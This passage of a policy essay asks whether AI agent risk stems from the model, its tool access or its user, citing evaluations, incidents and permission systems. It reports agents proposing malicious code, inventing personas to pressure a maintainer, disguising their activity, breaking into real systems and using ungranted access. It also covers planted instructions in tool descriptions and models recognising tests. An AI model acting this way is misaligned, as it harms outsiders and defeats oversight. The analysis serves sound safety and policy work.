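The Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven with other capable models, so the swap left open how much of an agent's danger comes from the model and how much from its connections. People who would control connections expect one model to do far more damage with wide access than with narrow access, and different models with the same access to do about as much damage. People who would control models expect the damage to differ widely between models with the same access, and the strongest models to be able to contribute to serious harm with no tools at all. Advocates of end-use controls expect the person giving the instructions to matter more than either the model or its connections.

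### One model, different tools

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed ways of improving a finished model, such as giving it tools, putting it in a better agent framework or having it choose among several answers. For each technique, the paper estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same gain on a benchmark. For most it was more than five times as much, and for some more than twenty. An improvement equivalent to five times the training compute would let a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, too few to come under the old American rule, perform on that benchmark like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26, which is above the rule's threshold.

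In later measurements, the effect of changing a model's framework ranges from no clear gain to nearly double the score. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench in the benchmark team's own framework and 78% in Anthropic's Claude Code. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published research from its code and data. After the team corrected grading errors, the Claude Code score rose to 95%.

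By contrast, METR found in *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) that neither Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, nor OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, significantly increased the length of the tasks that the model could complete compared with METR's own frameworks. Tools made a moderate difference in Google's 2025 results for Gemini 3 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The model answered 37.5% correctly without tools and 45.8% when it could search the web and run code.

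None of these tests measured harm. They create a problem for capability controls, because an official who tested Opus 4.5 in the wrong framework could have underrated it by about half. They are weaker evidence that connections matter more than the model, because METR's result suggests that replacing a framework that is already good enough may add little.

A better model can also succeed where earlier ones failed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to break into. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview solved one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of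 10.

### AISI's July 2026 incident

AISI's testing also produced the best-documented case of agents acting against real people. In late July 2026 the institute was using seven models to compare two cyber ranges. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to see the models' full capabilities. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from.

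According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff found that an agent running on Mythos 5 had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It had researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people files containing harmful code and left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

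The maintainer refused the change, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm in the real world. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions, distributed very unevenly among the models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Internet access was necessary. On a sealed network, the same agent could have written the same code and invented the same people, but it could not have contacted any maintainers. Yet all seven models had internet access, and only Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, in 21% and 3% of their runs respectively. The comparison is rough, because a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by permitted means. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

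The incident counts against relying on end-use controls alone. The user was a government safety institute running a legitimate test, and no check on the customer or its purpose would have found anything wrong. But the incident doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, where customers get models with the classifiers on. The agent also didn't break out of a sealed environment, since AISI had opened the connection itself.

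Anthropic had reported three incidents of its own a few days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a misconfigured test environment had accidentally connected models to the internet, although Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. In one case, Opus 4.7 failed to reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack, found a real website with the same name and broke into that. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Claude used only basic techniques in all three incidents, such as exploiting weak passwords. The internet connection seems to explain these incidents more than exceptional skill does. Anthropic said the guardrails on its released models would have blocked the behaviour.

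### Eight models with the same access

AISI then ran a study that was closer to a controlled comparison. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Each model had a cybersecurity challenge with a stated target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge. Another AI system simulated the responses to the models' commands, so nothing reached the real internet.

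| Developer | Model | Share of runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

With access held constant, the attack rate ranged from zero to more than half depending on the model. This contradicts the simplest version of the view that the danger lies in what a model is connected to. It doesn't clearly support capability controls either, because Mythos 5.1, a later version of the model at the top of the table, almost never attacked. No compute threshold would put the two models in different classes. They differ in their propensity to attack, which the case for capability controls barely addresses.

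Even the propensity figures may mislead. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, while Anthropic's newer models did so far more often. The newer models may behave better, or they may be better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its 32% figure is hard to interpret.

The models' reasons for stopping are better evidence about the role of connections. Opus 5 and several others mostly stopped because they judged an attack harmful or outside their task, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because obstacles blocked them. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up on a route after finding that the network blocked outgoing email and that a human-verification test kept it from opening a GitHub account. GPT-5.5's perfect score may therefore be due more to obstacles than to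 good intentions. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models stopped by obstacles could attack more often where attacking is easier.

Written warnings worked less reliably than obstacles. The researchers also recreated the original incident and edited Mythos 5's summary of its own work. After 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When they added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. When the researchers asked it directly, it often said that an attack would harm a real person. These results favour limiting what an agent can reach over telling it what it may do, although a model might give a warning more weight in the user's instructions than in a summary.

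### The Binance theft

Unlike AISI's incident, in which an agent went after outsiders, the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance involved outsiders hijacking an AI tool that was already inside the exchange. The thieves took about $6.3 billion in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Futurism's report on Binance's own investigation, the attackers had prepared for months, with steps that included sham job interviews and hijacking the AI tool.

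The tool belonged to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), argued that this was the only novelty and that the other steps needed no AI. If Segal is right, an ordinary model was enough for the thieves because somebody had already connected it to something valuable. Willison and Meta describe this danger in their warnings about combined permissions.

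We can't tell from one theft, however, whether the thieves would have failed if Binance had given the tool less access, or whether a model better at resisting planted instructions would have stopped them. North Korean hackers were robbing exchanges well before agents existed. The case is a good reason to limit what a company's tools can reach, but it is weak evidence of how much risk those limits would remove.

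### Why METR thought the risk was low

The best evidence that the danger depends on a model's capability comes from explanations of why harm has not occurred. Anthropic's models do much of the company's work, which gives them opportunities to cause harm that few customers' agents have. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate claims about the models' hidden capabilities, their alignment and the measures that would limit any damage. It concludes that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low.

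*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of that conclusion. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

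METR had relied on limited capability before. METR (2025) accepted that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 was low, partly because the model could not do very much. In May 2026, METR accepted that there was little risk of catastrophe from automated research, because later evidence indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields (METR, 2026). METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

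This reason gets weaker as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the risk from the July models low, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An official who looked only at permissions could miss this change, because a new model may make an agent's existing credentials far more dangerous.

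These are expert judgements, not measurements. The October review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. They considered only catastrophes caused by the models' own misbehaviour, so a low rating does not cover a hijacked agent or a customer who wants to build a weapon. The rating is also compatible with AISI's incident, because a model that cannot cause a catastrophe may still be able to harass a programmer.

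### Controlled information from a chat window

A model can do some kinds of harm through a chat window alone. The Law Reform Institute tested whether public models would produce technical data controlled under the ITAR, working with an expert who had analysed commodity jurisdiction requests for the State Department. It asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without jailbreaks, on several categories of the US Munitions List. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*.

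The institute acknowledges that this was a proof of concept. Nobody built anything from the answers to see whether they were correct, and the institute has not named the categories because that would help people get round the rules. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the test or judge how serious the information was. The Munitions List covers minor parts of weapons as well as critical ones, so controlled information is not necessarily dangerous. The article also does not report what a competent engineer with a search engine could have found in the same time, a comparison needed to show how much the models added.

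A model trained largely on public text can do more than repeat public information, because it can combine scattered facts into a design that nobody has published. The export rules exclude information that is already public, but Just Security argues that such a design may be controlled even if every fact in it was public. It also argues that a private answer to one person does not count as publication.

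Removing the agent's tools would not have changed these results. Nor would requiring a licence for the model weights, since the person asking needs only a web browser. Controls would have to apply to the running model, through filters on its answers or limits on who may use it. Both are difficult. Deciding whether a document is controlled can take an expert hours, and the answer depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can misstate. Blocking everything related to a controlled subject would make the models much less useful to ordinary engineers. Developers could more easily control use by their own staff, for whom the article recommends the logging, screening and training that universities and defence companies already use.

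### Harms sorted by what they need

Much of the disagreement comes from people having different harms in mind:

| What the harm needs | Example | Control on the model | Control on access | Control on use and user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only text | A stranger gets missile design data from a chatbot | Works if it covers hosted use as well as weights | Misses it, because a person takes the next step | Works if the provider knows who is asking or why |
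| Access and ordinary skill | A hijacked email agent forwards private files | Misses it, because weaker models can do this too | Works | Misses it, because the user is innocent |
| Access and unusual skill | An agent breaks into a well-defended network unaided | Works if the threshold is low enough | Works unless the agent finds a way round it | Works only if somebody intends the attack |

A stolen copy of the weights would defeat the access column altogether, since the thief decides what to connect.

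Small details can move a harm from one row to another. If a person copies exploit code from a chat window, the harm belongs in the first row, but if an agent runs the same code, the harm belongs in one of the other two. The engineering firm could stop its document assistant from revealing controlled designs to a foreign engineer by disconnecting the folder that holds them, whereas no limit on tools could stop a model from revealing knowledge stored in its weights. The firm's harm therefore depends on the connection, even though it consists of text and so seems to belong in the first row.

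Harms also move out of the third row over time. Several less capable models found the flaws that led Washington to restrict Fable. Once small, cheap models can cause a harm, a control on frontier models no longer prevents it, and whoever runs the agent has to rely on limiting the agent's access.

The software company's coding agent usually falls in the second row, where the worry is that a mistaken or planted command will delete live data. The targeting component usually falls there too, since Ukraine's army uses models far too small for any threshold to cover. If the component ranks a school as a target, the harm depends on what the planning software and the officers do with the list. If it works exactly as its owners intend, neither the model nor the connection has failed, and whether a government should have allowed the sale depends on which army is using it.

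### An experiment that could settle more of it

AISI has tested eight models with the same access, which is half of the work needed to answer this question. The other half would be to run the same scenarios while narrowing the access in steps. An agent could first use the open internet freely, then post only through one account whose messages a person reviewed, then only read, and finally use no outside network at all. Each model would run in both a common framework and its developer's own, so that a poor framework would not be mistaken for a weak model.

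The results might not divide neatly into two shares. Suppose 100 runs of each combination produced this many harmful outcomes (the numbers are invented):

| | Narrow access | Wide access |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0 | 5 |
| Stronger model | 2 | 60 |

Widening access adds 5 harmful outcomes with the weaker model and 58 with the stronger one. Replacing the weaker model with the stronger one adds 2 under narrow access and 55 under wide access. Making both changes adds 60, of which 53 occur only when wide access and the stronger model are combined, so removing either would prevent those 53. Averaging each pair of figures obscures this by attributing 31.5 of the 60 to access and 28.5 to the model. If real results looked like this, a regulator could sensibly choose whichever control was cheaper to enforce. If instead the weaker model with wide access produced 55, the case for controlling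 access would be much stronger.

The middle steps would test the sharpest disagreement. If the connection view is right, the eight models should become more alike as their access narrows, and all of them should be close to zero well before the last step. If capable models keep finding ways around partial limits, the gap between models should persist. The real incident gives some reason to expect a persistent gap, because the agent used Tor to get past some of GitHub's network restrictions.

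A full version would also have the same agents work for an honest user, an honest user whose email contains a planted command, and someone who wants to do damage. This would test the end-use view, which none of the evidence so far does. Testing for harm by text would need a separate trial, in which experts grade designs without knowing whether the person who produced them had access to a model or only a search engine.

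Such a trial would be expensive, and the models might recognise it as a test. GPT-6 Astra's suspicions suggest that the simulation would have to be much more convincing than AISI's. The trial would measure how dangerous each combination is, but to find out how common each one is, an official would need records of what access companies and customers really give their agents.

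## Can permissions be specified, checked and kept fixed?

A record of an agent's access helps an official only if it is accurate and stays accurate. The number of operations used to train a model is fixed once training ends, but an agent's permissions are spread over several pieces of software, and its user can change some of them with a click. A law that classifies agents by permission therefore has to base the classification on something that is stable enough.

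### How an agent gets its permissions

The simplest method is to ask for permissions once, when the user installs a program. Smartphones have largely moved to run-time permissions, where an app asks for access to the camera or the user's location when it needs them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, argue that neither method suits agents well. Asking at installation requires the developer to know in advance what the program will need, but an agent works this out during the task. Asking at run time suits an app that uses a few resources, but an agent may need many pieces of data for one request, and constant questions would defeat the purpose of automation.

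Agents also get permissions through the harness's list of tools and through delegated account access, where a user logs in to a service such as Gmail to give the agent a limited token. A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer that contains only the folders and network connections the agent is meant to have. An approval prompt makes the harness wait until the user accepts or refuses a particular action.

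These methods can contradict one another. Suppose the law firm's document assistant has a mail token that allows sending, but no tool for sending. An inspector would record that the assistant can send mail after checking only the token, but that it can't after checking only the tool list. The tool list is the better guide unless the firm gives the assistant a command line and stores the token where the assistant can read it. The assistant could then write a short program that sends mail without the tool.

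### Who or what enforces a permission

*How Agents Ask for Permission*, a survey by Alexandra Michael and Franziska Roesner of the University of Washington, reviewed 21 papers and systems from 2024 to 2026 that let individual users set an agent's permissions. Twelve enforce the rules deterministically, meaning that either ordinary code gives the same answer to the same request every time or the user decides. Most of the others rely on an AI model to judge each action or to write the code that judges it. Such a model can be inconsistent, and an attacker can mislead it with planted text.

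Eleven of the systems have rules written in formal mathematical terms, but none has a proof that its enforcement code works correctly. Michael and Roesner think such proofs are worth attempting because the enforcement code is a small part of an agent. Only six systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it, and two of those allow changes only between sessions.

Commercial agents did better on changing permissions and worse on most other points. Michael and Roesner tested five of them in May and June 2026:

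| Agent | How it handled permissions | What the user could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | The user chose "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval" for each action | Stop an AI reviewer from sometimes approving actions under "Needs approval", except by cutting off the tool |
| Claude Cowork | Asked the user | Withdraw access to a folder from an old session within the app |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked about every action that needed permission | Approve actions in advance |
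| ChatGPT, agent mode | Offered no permission settings for its remote browser | Approve or refuse what it did there, such as opening Gmail |
| Codex | Asked the user, with an optional AI reviewer | Use the reviewer for some tools and not others |

The Claude chatbot's result is the most awkward for a legal category, because an inspector who copied down its settings would have recorded a safeguard that did not always operate. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded that no approval was required. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and told Anthropic in July. Creating a draft is a minor action, and these products change so often that the behaviour may already be gone.

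Limits that exist only as instructions to the model are weaker still. Some agents keep their safety rules in text files that the model reads at the start of a session. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that text the model reads later can override these rules. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that tested models sometimes used access nobody had granted them, in 3.1% of scenarios for Mythos 5.2 and 39% for Mythos 5. A legal category would be safer if it relied on limits enforced by software outside the model.

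### A common vocabulary

An official could not compare agents' access if every company described it in its own words. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) shows that a shared list of terms is possible. The system it presents covers tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to outside resources. Small programs called MCP servers supply these tools, which might read files or fetch web pages.

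The researchers found 16 uses of agents in the academic literature and matched each to the permissions an Android phone app would need for the same work. Drafting legal documents, for example, needs internet access and the ability to read and write files. They then dropped permissions that make sense only on a phone, merged overlapping ones and added some that desktop programs need. The result is a list of 18 capabilities, such as reading files, deleting files, making outgoing network connections, recording sound and running system commands. (In this system "capability" means a kind of access, not what a model is able to do.)

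Each MCP server comes with a manifest, a short file that lists which of the 18 kinds of access it needs. When the agent runs, the user narrows each of these to a specific permission. "Read files" might become permission to read one project folder, and "outgoing network connections" might become permission to contact one website. The server runs inside a sandbox that blocks everything else, and if the agent requests a kind of access that isn't in the manifest, the system stops it. In one test, a server that claimed to look up places on Google Maps secretly switched to a different internet address. The attack failed because the sandbox allowed only the Google address.

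Bühler and colleagues also had AI models write manifests for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. About three-quarters never replied. The reported accuracy of 80.9% corresponds to 17 of the 21 developers who gave a verdict, which is encouraging, but the group is small and probably unusual. None of the 21 pointed out a missing capability. The researchers' own check of 48 servers was less reassuring. The AI's manifest matched the human one exactly for 28 servers, but the other 20 manifests had 29 errors, 23 of which were omissions. Omissions are worse than other errors for a regulator because they make an agent look safer than it is.

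Two people each spent eight hours writing the 48 manifests by hand, or about 20 minutes of work per server. That is fast enough for a company to write a manifest before connecting a tool, and for an inspector to repeat the work on a sample.

A shared vocabulary alone does not produce useful classes. According to the generated manifests, 83% of the servers needed outgoing network access and 74% needed to read files, so at least 57% needed both. Requiring a licence for that combination would cover most popular tools. Like NIST's read-and-write grid, the vocabulary also leaves out purpose.

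The sandbox has a similar limitation. One malicious server in the tests was supposed only to provide the time, but its description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments to another address. The agent already had permission to use the payment service, so the transfer did not violate the manifest and AgentBound could not stop it.

### Grants that contain other grants

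Some permissions are so broad that they make the rest of the list uninformative. The usual example is access to a shell, the command line through which a user can run almost any program on a computer. An agent with shell access may be able to read, change and delete files, contact websites and install new tools, even if its manifest lists only the ability to run commands.

Bühler and colleagues ran into this problem with servers that control an Android phone connected to the computer. When the AI used Android's own list of permissions, it recorded separate permissions such as reading text messages, using the camera and finding the phone's location. AgentBound's list covered all of these with a single entry for running system commands. The researchers consider the shorter description correct, because the server itself only sends commands to the phone. But an official checking which agents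 can read people's text messages would learn more from the longer description.

The practical approach is to classify a shell together with the sandbox around it. If the software company's coding agent has a shell in a sandbox with a copy of the code and no network connection, the worst it can do is destroy the copy. If it has the same shell on an engineer's laptop, it can use every password and connection the engineer has left there. A form that recorded only whether an agent has a shell would put both cases in the same class.

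### Approval by habit

A person's approval of a specific action at a specific time is weaker evidence of permission if they have stopped reading the approval prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command that appeared among routine requests. A lawyer who has approved thirty harmless searches may well approve the next request, even if it attaches a client's file to an outgoing email.

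People also misjudge permissions when they have time to think. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by telling it what data it could share in situations involving health, money and entertainment. Participants often allowed more than they needed to, or too little for the assistant to do its job. But their choices were fairly consistent and often resembled other people's, so the researchers built a model to predict them. The model was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% for its most confident predictions. Its accuracy fell to 66.9% when it had no record of a person's earlier choices.

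A predictor like this could spare users many interruptions, but inspectors would have less to check, because the permission would no longer be written down before the agent acted. It would be a guess about what the user would have said, and on these figures roughly one guess in seven would be wrong. Courts or legislators would have to decide whether such a guess counts as the user's authorisation, particularly when a third party suffers the harm.

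### Inherited authority

A program that starts another program often passes on its own rights. Many MCP servers run this way, so a tool that needs only a weather website may be able to read everything the agent can. Bühler and colleagues demonstrated the risk by writing a server that steals a user's private key for logging in to other computers. The server read the key and sent it out when run normally. Blocking the network stopped it from sending the key but not from reading it. Restricting its file access as well stopped it from reading the key.

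Sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of its work, can inherit authority in the same way. Suppose the coding agent starts a helper to run tests, and the harness copies all its settings to the helper, including the password for the live customer systems. The company's records may then list only one of the two agents that can use the password, and the helper may be running a different model that nobody has assessed for the job. The harness can prevent this by passing on only what the task needs, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends, but it has to do so every time.

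It seems best to classify an agent and all the helpers it can start as one group, with the access of its most powerful member. A company would then have a reason to limit the access its helpers inherit, because one careless grant would put the whole group in a higher class. This would work less well if a helper belonged to another company, which might refuse to say what its agent can access.

### Access that changes during a task

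Pirch and colleagues studied OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, and similar systems that run on a user's own computer. These agents can install "skills" written by strangers or change their own code, so what they can do may change within days of their owner setting them up. Online marketplaces offer more than a million skills.

A list of installed skills would not be enough to determine what an agent will do either. A skill is mostly a written description of how to reach a goal, sometimes with new tools attached, and the model selects which tools to use during the task. The same skill can therefore lead to different actions depending on the model, the task and any other text the agent has processed.

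Companies may also want to change an agent's access partway through a task, for safety. An agent that starts with trusted files may later open a suspicious web page, which makes its original access too wide. *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Microsoft described controls for this on 19 October 2026. One would tie an agent's authority to its assignment and the time needed to finish it. Another would keep assessing how risky the agent's activity looks, and a third would use that assessment to narrow access or ask for human approval. An agent could lose the ability to change company data but still read it, so it could continue working. At the highest risk levels, the company could isolate the agent or shut it down.

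Microsoft would also require each agent to have a sponsoring employee, and the agent could not receive any authority that employee lacked. An auditor would have a definite limit to check, but the agent's maximum access would depend on the sponsor's job. Two copies of the same agent could have very different limits if a trainee sponsored one and the head of finance sponsored the other.

### Does every change need a new classification?

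If the law classified an agent by its permissions at each moment, Microsoft's controls could move the agent into a lower class when a warning appeared and back again an hour later. No licensing office could keep up with these changes, and a company might hesitate to narrow an agent's access if each change meant paperwork.

The alternative is to classify an agent by its declared maximum permissions. AgentBound already separates this maximum from the specific permissions granted, since the manifest lists the kinds of access a server may ever have and the user's grants fill in the details. The agent would need a new classification only if the manifest itself changed, not if the grants changed within its limits. The table applies both approaches to the software company's coding agent.

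| Change | Classified by current permissions | Classified by declared maximum |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer lets it read another folder of code | Needs checking | No change |
| A security control removes write access for an hour | Lower class, then back | No change |
| The company adds a password for live customer systems | Higher class | Higher class, unless the declaration already covered it |
| Its sponsor is promoted and can now see payroll records | No change until the agent gets access | Higher class, if the sponsor's rights set the maximum |

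The declared maximum is the more workable basis for a law. It is recorded before any dispute, like the documents from the time of development that matter under the "specially designed" test, but software can also enforce it.

If agents are classified by the permissions companies declare, a company could declare far more access than its agent needs so that it never has to file again. If many companies did this, most agents would end up in the top class. Charging more or requiring more safeguards for higher classes would discourage this. A company could also declare too little access, but if a sandbox enforced the declaration, the agent would fail at its work and the company would quickly notice.

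Classifying agents by their permissions works least well for agents that can extend themselves. If an agent can install any skill and rewrite its own code, the only dependable limit on what it can reach is the access of the computer account it runs under. On a personal laptop, that account may have access to nearly everything its owner does online. A regulator could reasonably put such an agent in the highest class until someone confined it, though this would be hard to enforce against hobbyists who run one at home.

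### Open weights

Permissions also need someone willing to enforce them. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that role because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, it cannot recall the copies.

Tokens, tool lists and sandboxes are all outside the weights, so a hospital can confine a model it downloads as tightly as one it rents, but only if it chooses to. OpenAI can remove a connector from every Dots agent at once, but nobody has that control over every copy of a published model.

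In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, yet argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints".

Export law offers one way to look for those chokepoints. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item abroad. When a closed model gives controlled information to a foreign user, Just Security reasons that the exporter is the company that developed the model and gave the user access, because it can screen users and add safeguards. Under strict civil liability, the company could still be liable even if a user had tricked the model. The analysis expressly excludes open weights. If the same reasoning were applied to them, the exporter would more likely be whoever runs or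 connects the copy, because the developer can no longer screen users.

dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* makes a similar case by comparing AI with cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers pass a test, and bars need licences that they can lose. Each rule applies to whoever controls that part of the risk. For an agent built on open weights, the law could apply to the host, the integrator or the user.

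Hosts are the easiest to find. Many customers won't run a large model themselves, and Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes a Chinese strategy of giving weights away and selling the technology around them. A company that runs the model for others can usually see which tools its customers' agents have, because the harness normally sends descriptions of them with each request. The host could refuse requests that included, say, a tool for controlling weapons, although a customer could disguise the description. A data centre that only rents out chips sees much less. The November rule on rented chips is accordingly based on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets, not on what its agents may do. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, says the rule will bring much more scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres.

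Integrators know more about an agent's permissions than the model's developer does. A contractor that connects an open model to a strike-planning system, for example, chooses the credentials, writes the connector and can put a manifest in its records. A duty to declare and enforce permissions would apply to the contractor equally whether the model was open or closed. But anyone with some programming skill can be an integrator, and most will never have heard of the duty.

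Some users don't want limits. Authorities can punish them for what they do with an agent, or for building one without the required controls, if they can find them and have jurisdiction. If an army downloads a model's weights, connects the model to its own weapons and runs everything on its own computers, no outside host or integrator can refuse the army, which alone decides what the agent may do.

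## Existing rules that turn on an agent's tools, setting or limits

Most rules can't reach an army that runs a downloaded model on its own computers, so a government that wants to classify agents must do so earlier, when a company sells, licenses or deploys them. China has proposed measuring what agent technology can do, while the European Union considers a system's purpose. Singapore advises companies to limit their agents' tools, and Utah has approved a medical AI that may prescribe only from a short list.

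### The thresholds in China's draft export list

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of exports that are banned or require a licence. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, and Announcement No. 48 lists agents separately from large models. A company could therefore need a licence to export the agent technology built around a model even if it could export the model freely.

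The draft would restrict technology that meets any row of this table, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a magazine article about the proposal:

| Technology | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Large models | 10^26 operations, or 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top 10 |
| Agents: planning | Splits a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with 80% accuracy in splitting and 90% success on the subtasks |
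| Agents: coordination | At least 60 agents working at once, taking no more than twice as long as one agent, with 85% consistency |
| Agents: tool use | At least 200 third-party tools, with 90% accuracy in choosing among them and 90% success in combining three or more |
| Agents: real-time decisions | Plans 20 steps deep or runs 10 agents at once, controls at least 10 units with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds, and beats 90% of humans on standard game benchmarks |

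The first model threshold is the same number of operations as in the abandoned American rule. The other two cover models that a count of operations might miss. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but 荣 places it in the top ten. A ranking is an unstable basis for a legal category, because a model can drop out of the top ten when competitors release better ones, even if its own weights haven't changed.

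The agent thresholds measure performance, and the planning threshold is lower than it looks. If an agent completes each subtask 90% of the time, and the subtasks succeed or fail independently, it completes 20 in a row only about 12% of the time (0.9^20). An agent that fails seven out of eight long tasks could therefore need an export licence. In practice, agents notice and fix some of their mistakes, so the real success rate might be higher.

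The tool-use threshold counts the tools that the technology supports, whatever a particular customer connects, so it doesn't test an agent's access. A research assistant that can search 200 read-only databases could meet it, while a simple agent whose only tool makes bank transfers would not, though it could do far more damage. In the terms used for the law firm's assistant and the coding agent, China would control agents by capability, and would measure the capability of the whole agent instead of the model alone.

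This is a problem for companies that sell a harness without a model. How often an agent chooses the right tool depends on both, so a harness alone has no success rate. The exporter would have to test it with some model, and a harness that fell short with a small model might pass with a large one.

荣 expects the general agent frameworks of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu to fall under the first three agent rows if the companies transfer them abroad. The last row describes technology with obvious military uses, but it could also affect the video-game-playing systems that NetEase and Tencent built, which already beat 99% of top human players. The companies could still sell the games abroad, but they would need a licence to transfer the decision engine behind them.

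### When the setting turns a licence into a ban

China would ban the export of high-performance agents "specially or mainly" for highly sensitive settings, such as critical information infrastructure, defence and core government work, according to the wording reproduced in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). High performance means meeting the thresholds for restricted agents. An agent that meets those thresholds but does not mainly serve a sensitive setting would need an export licence, and an agent below them would fall outside both categories.

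Summaries can easily omit both conditions. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes a ban on agents "that serve" these settings. That description would cover an ordinary office agent once a ministry bought it, but the Chinese wording would not if most of the agent's customers were outside these settings.

The word "mainly" excludes some of the products that the releases would exclude in the American "specially designed" test, without requiring the developer's papers. But if "mainly" refers to actual use, an agent sold to hospitals and power stations could become a prohibited item because the power stations bought more copies that year, a problem the American test avoids. It is also unclear whose infrastructure and defence the ministries mean. The phrase for critical infrastructure includes the word "national", which fits a worry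 about exposing how China runs its own systems better than a worry about arming foreigners. On that reading, an agent built only for a foreign army might fall outside the ban, though other Chinese export rules could still apply.

For models, the corresponding ban depends on training data. China would prohibit the export of large models that companies trained on the country's "core data" and then used to provide services, and restrict those trained on "important data", a less sensitive legal category. The draft would also control two kinds of technology by function, banning exports of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code and restricting exports of AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports the ministries' stated concern that attackers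 could use such code against sensitive systems and get past national defences.

### Registration, ownership and hosted access

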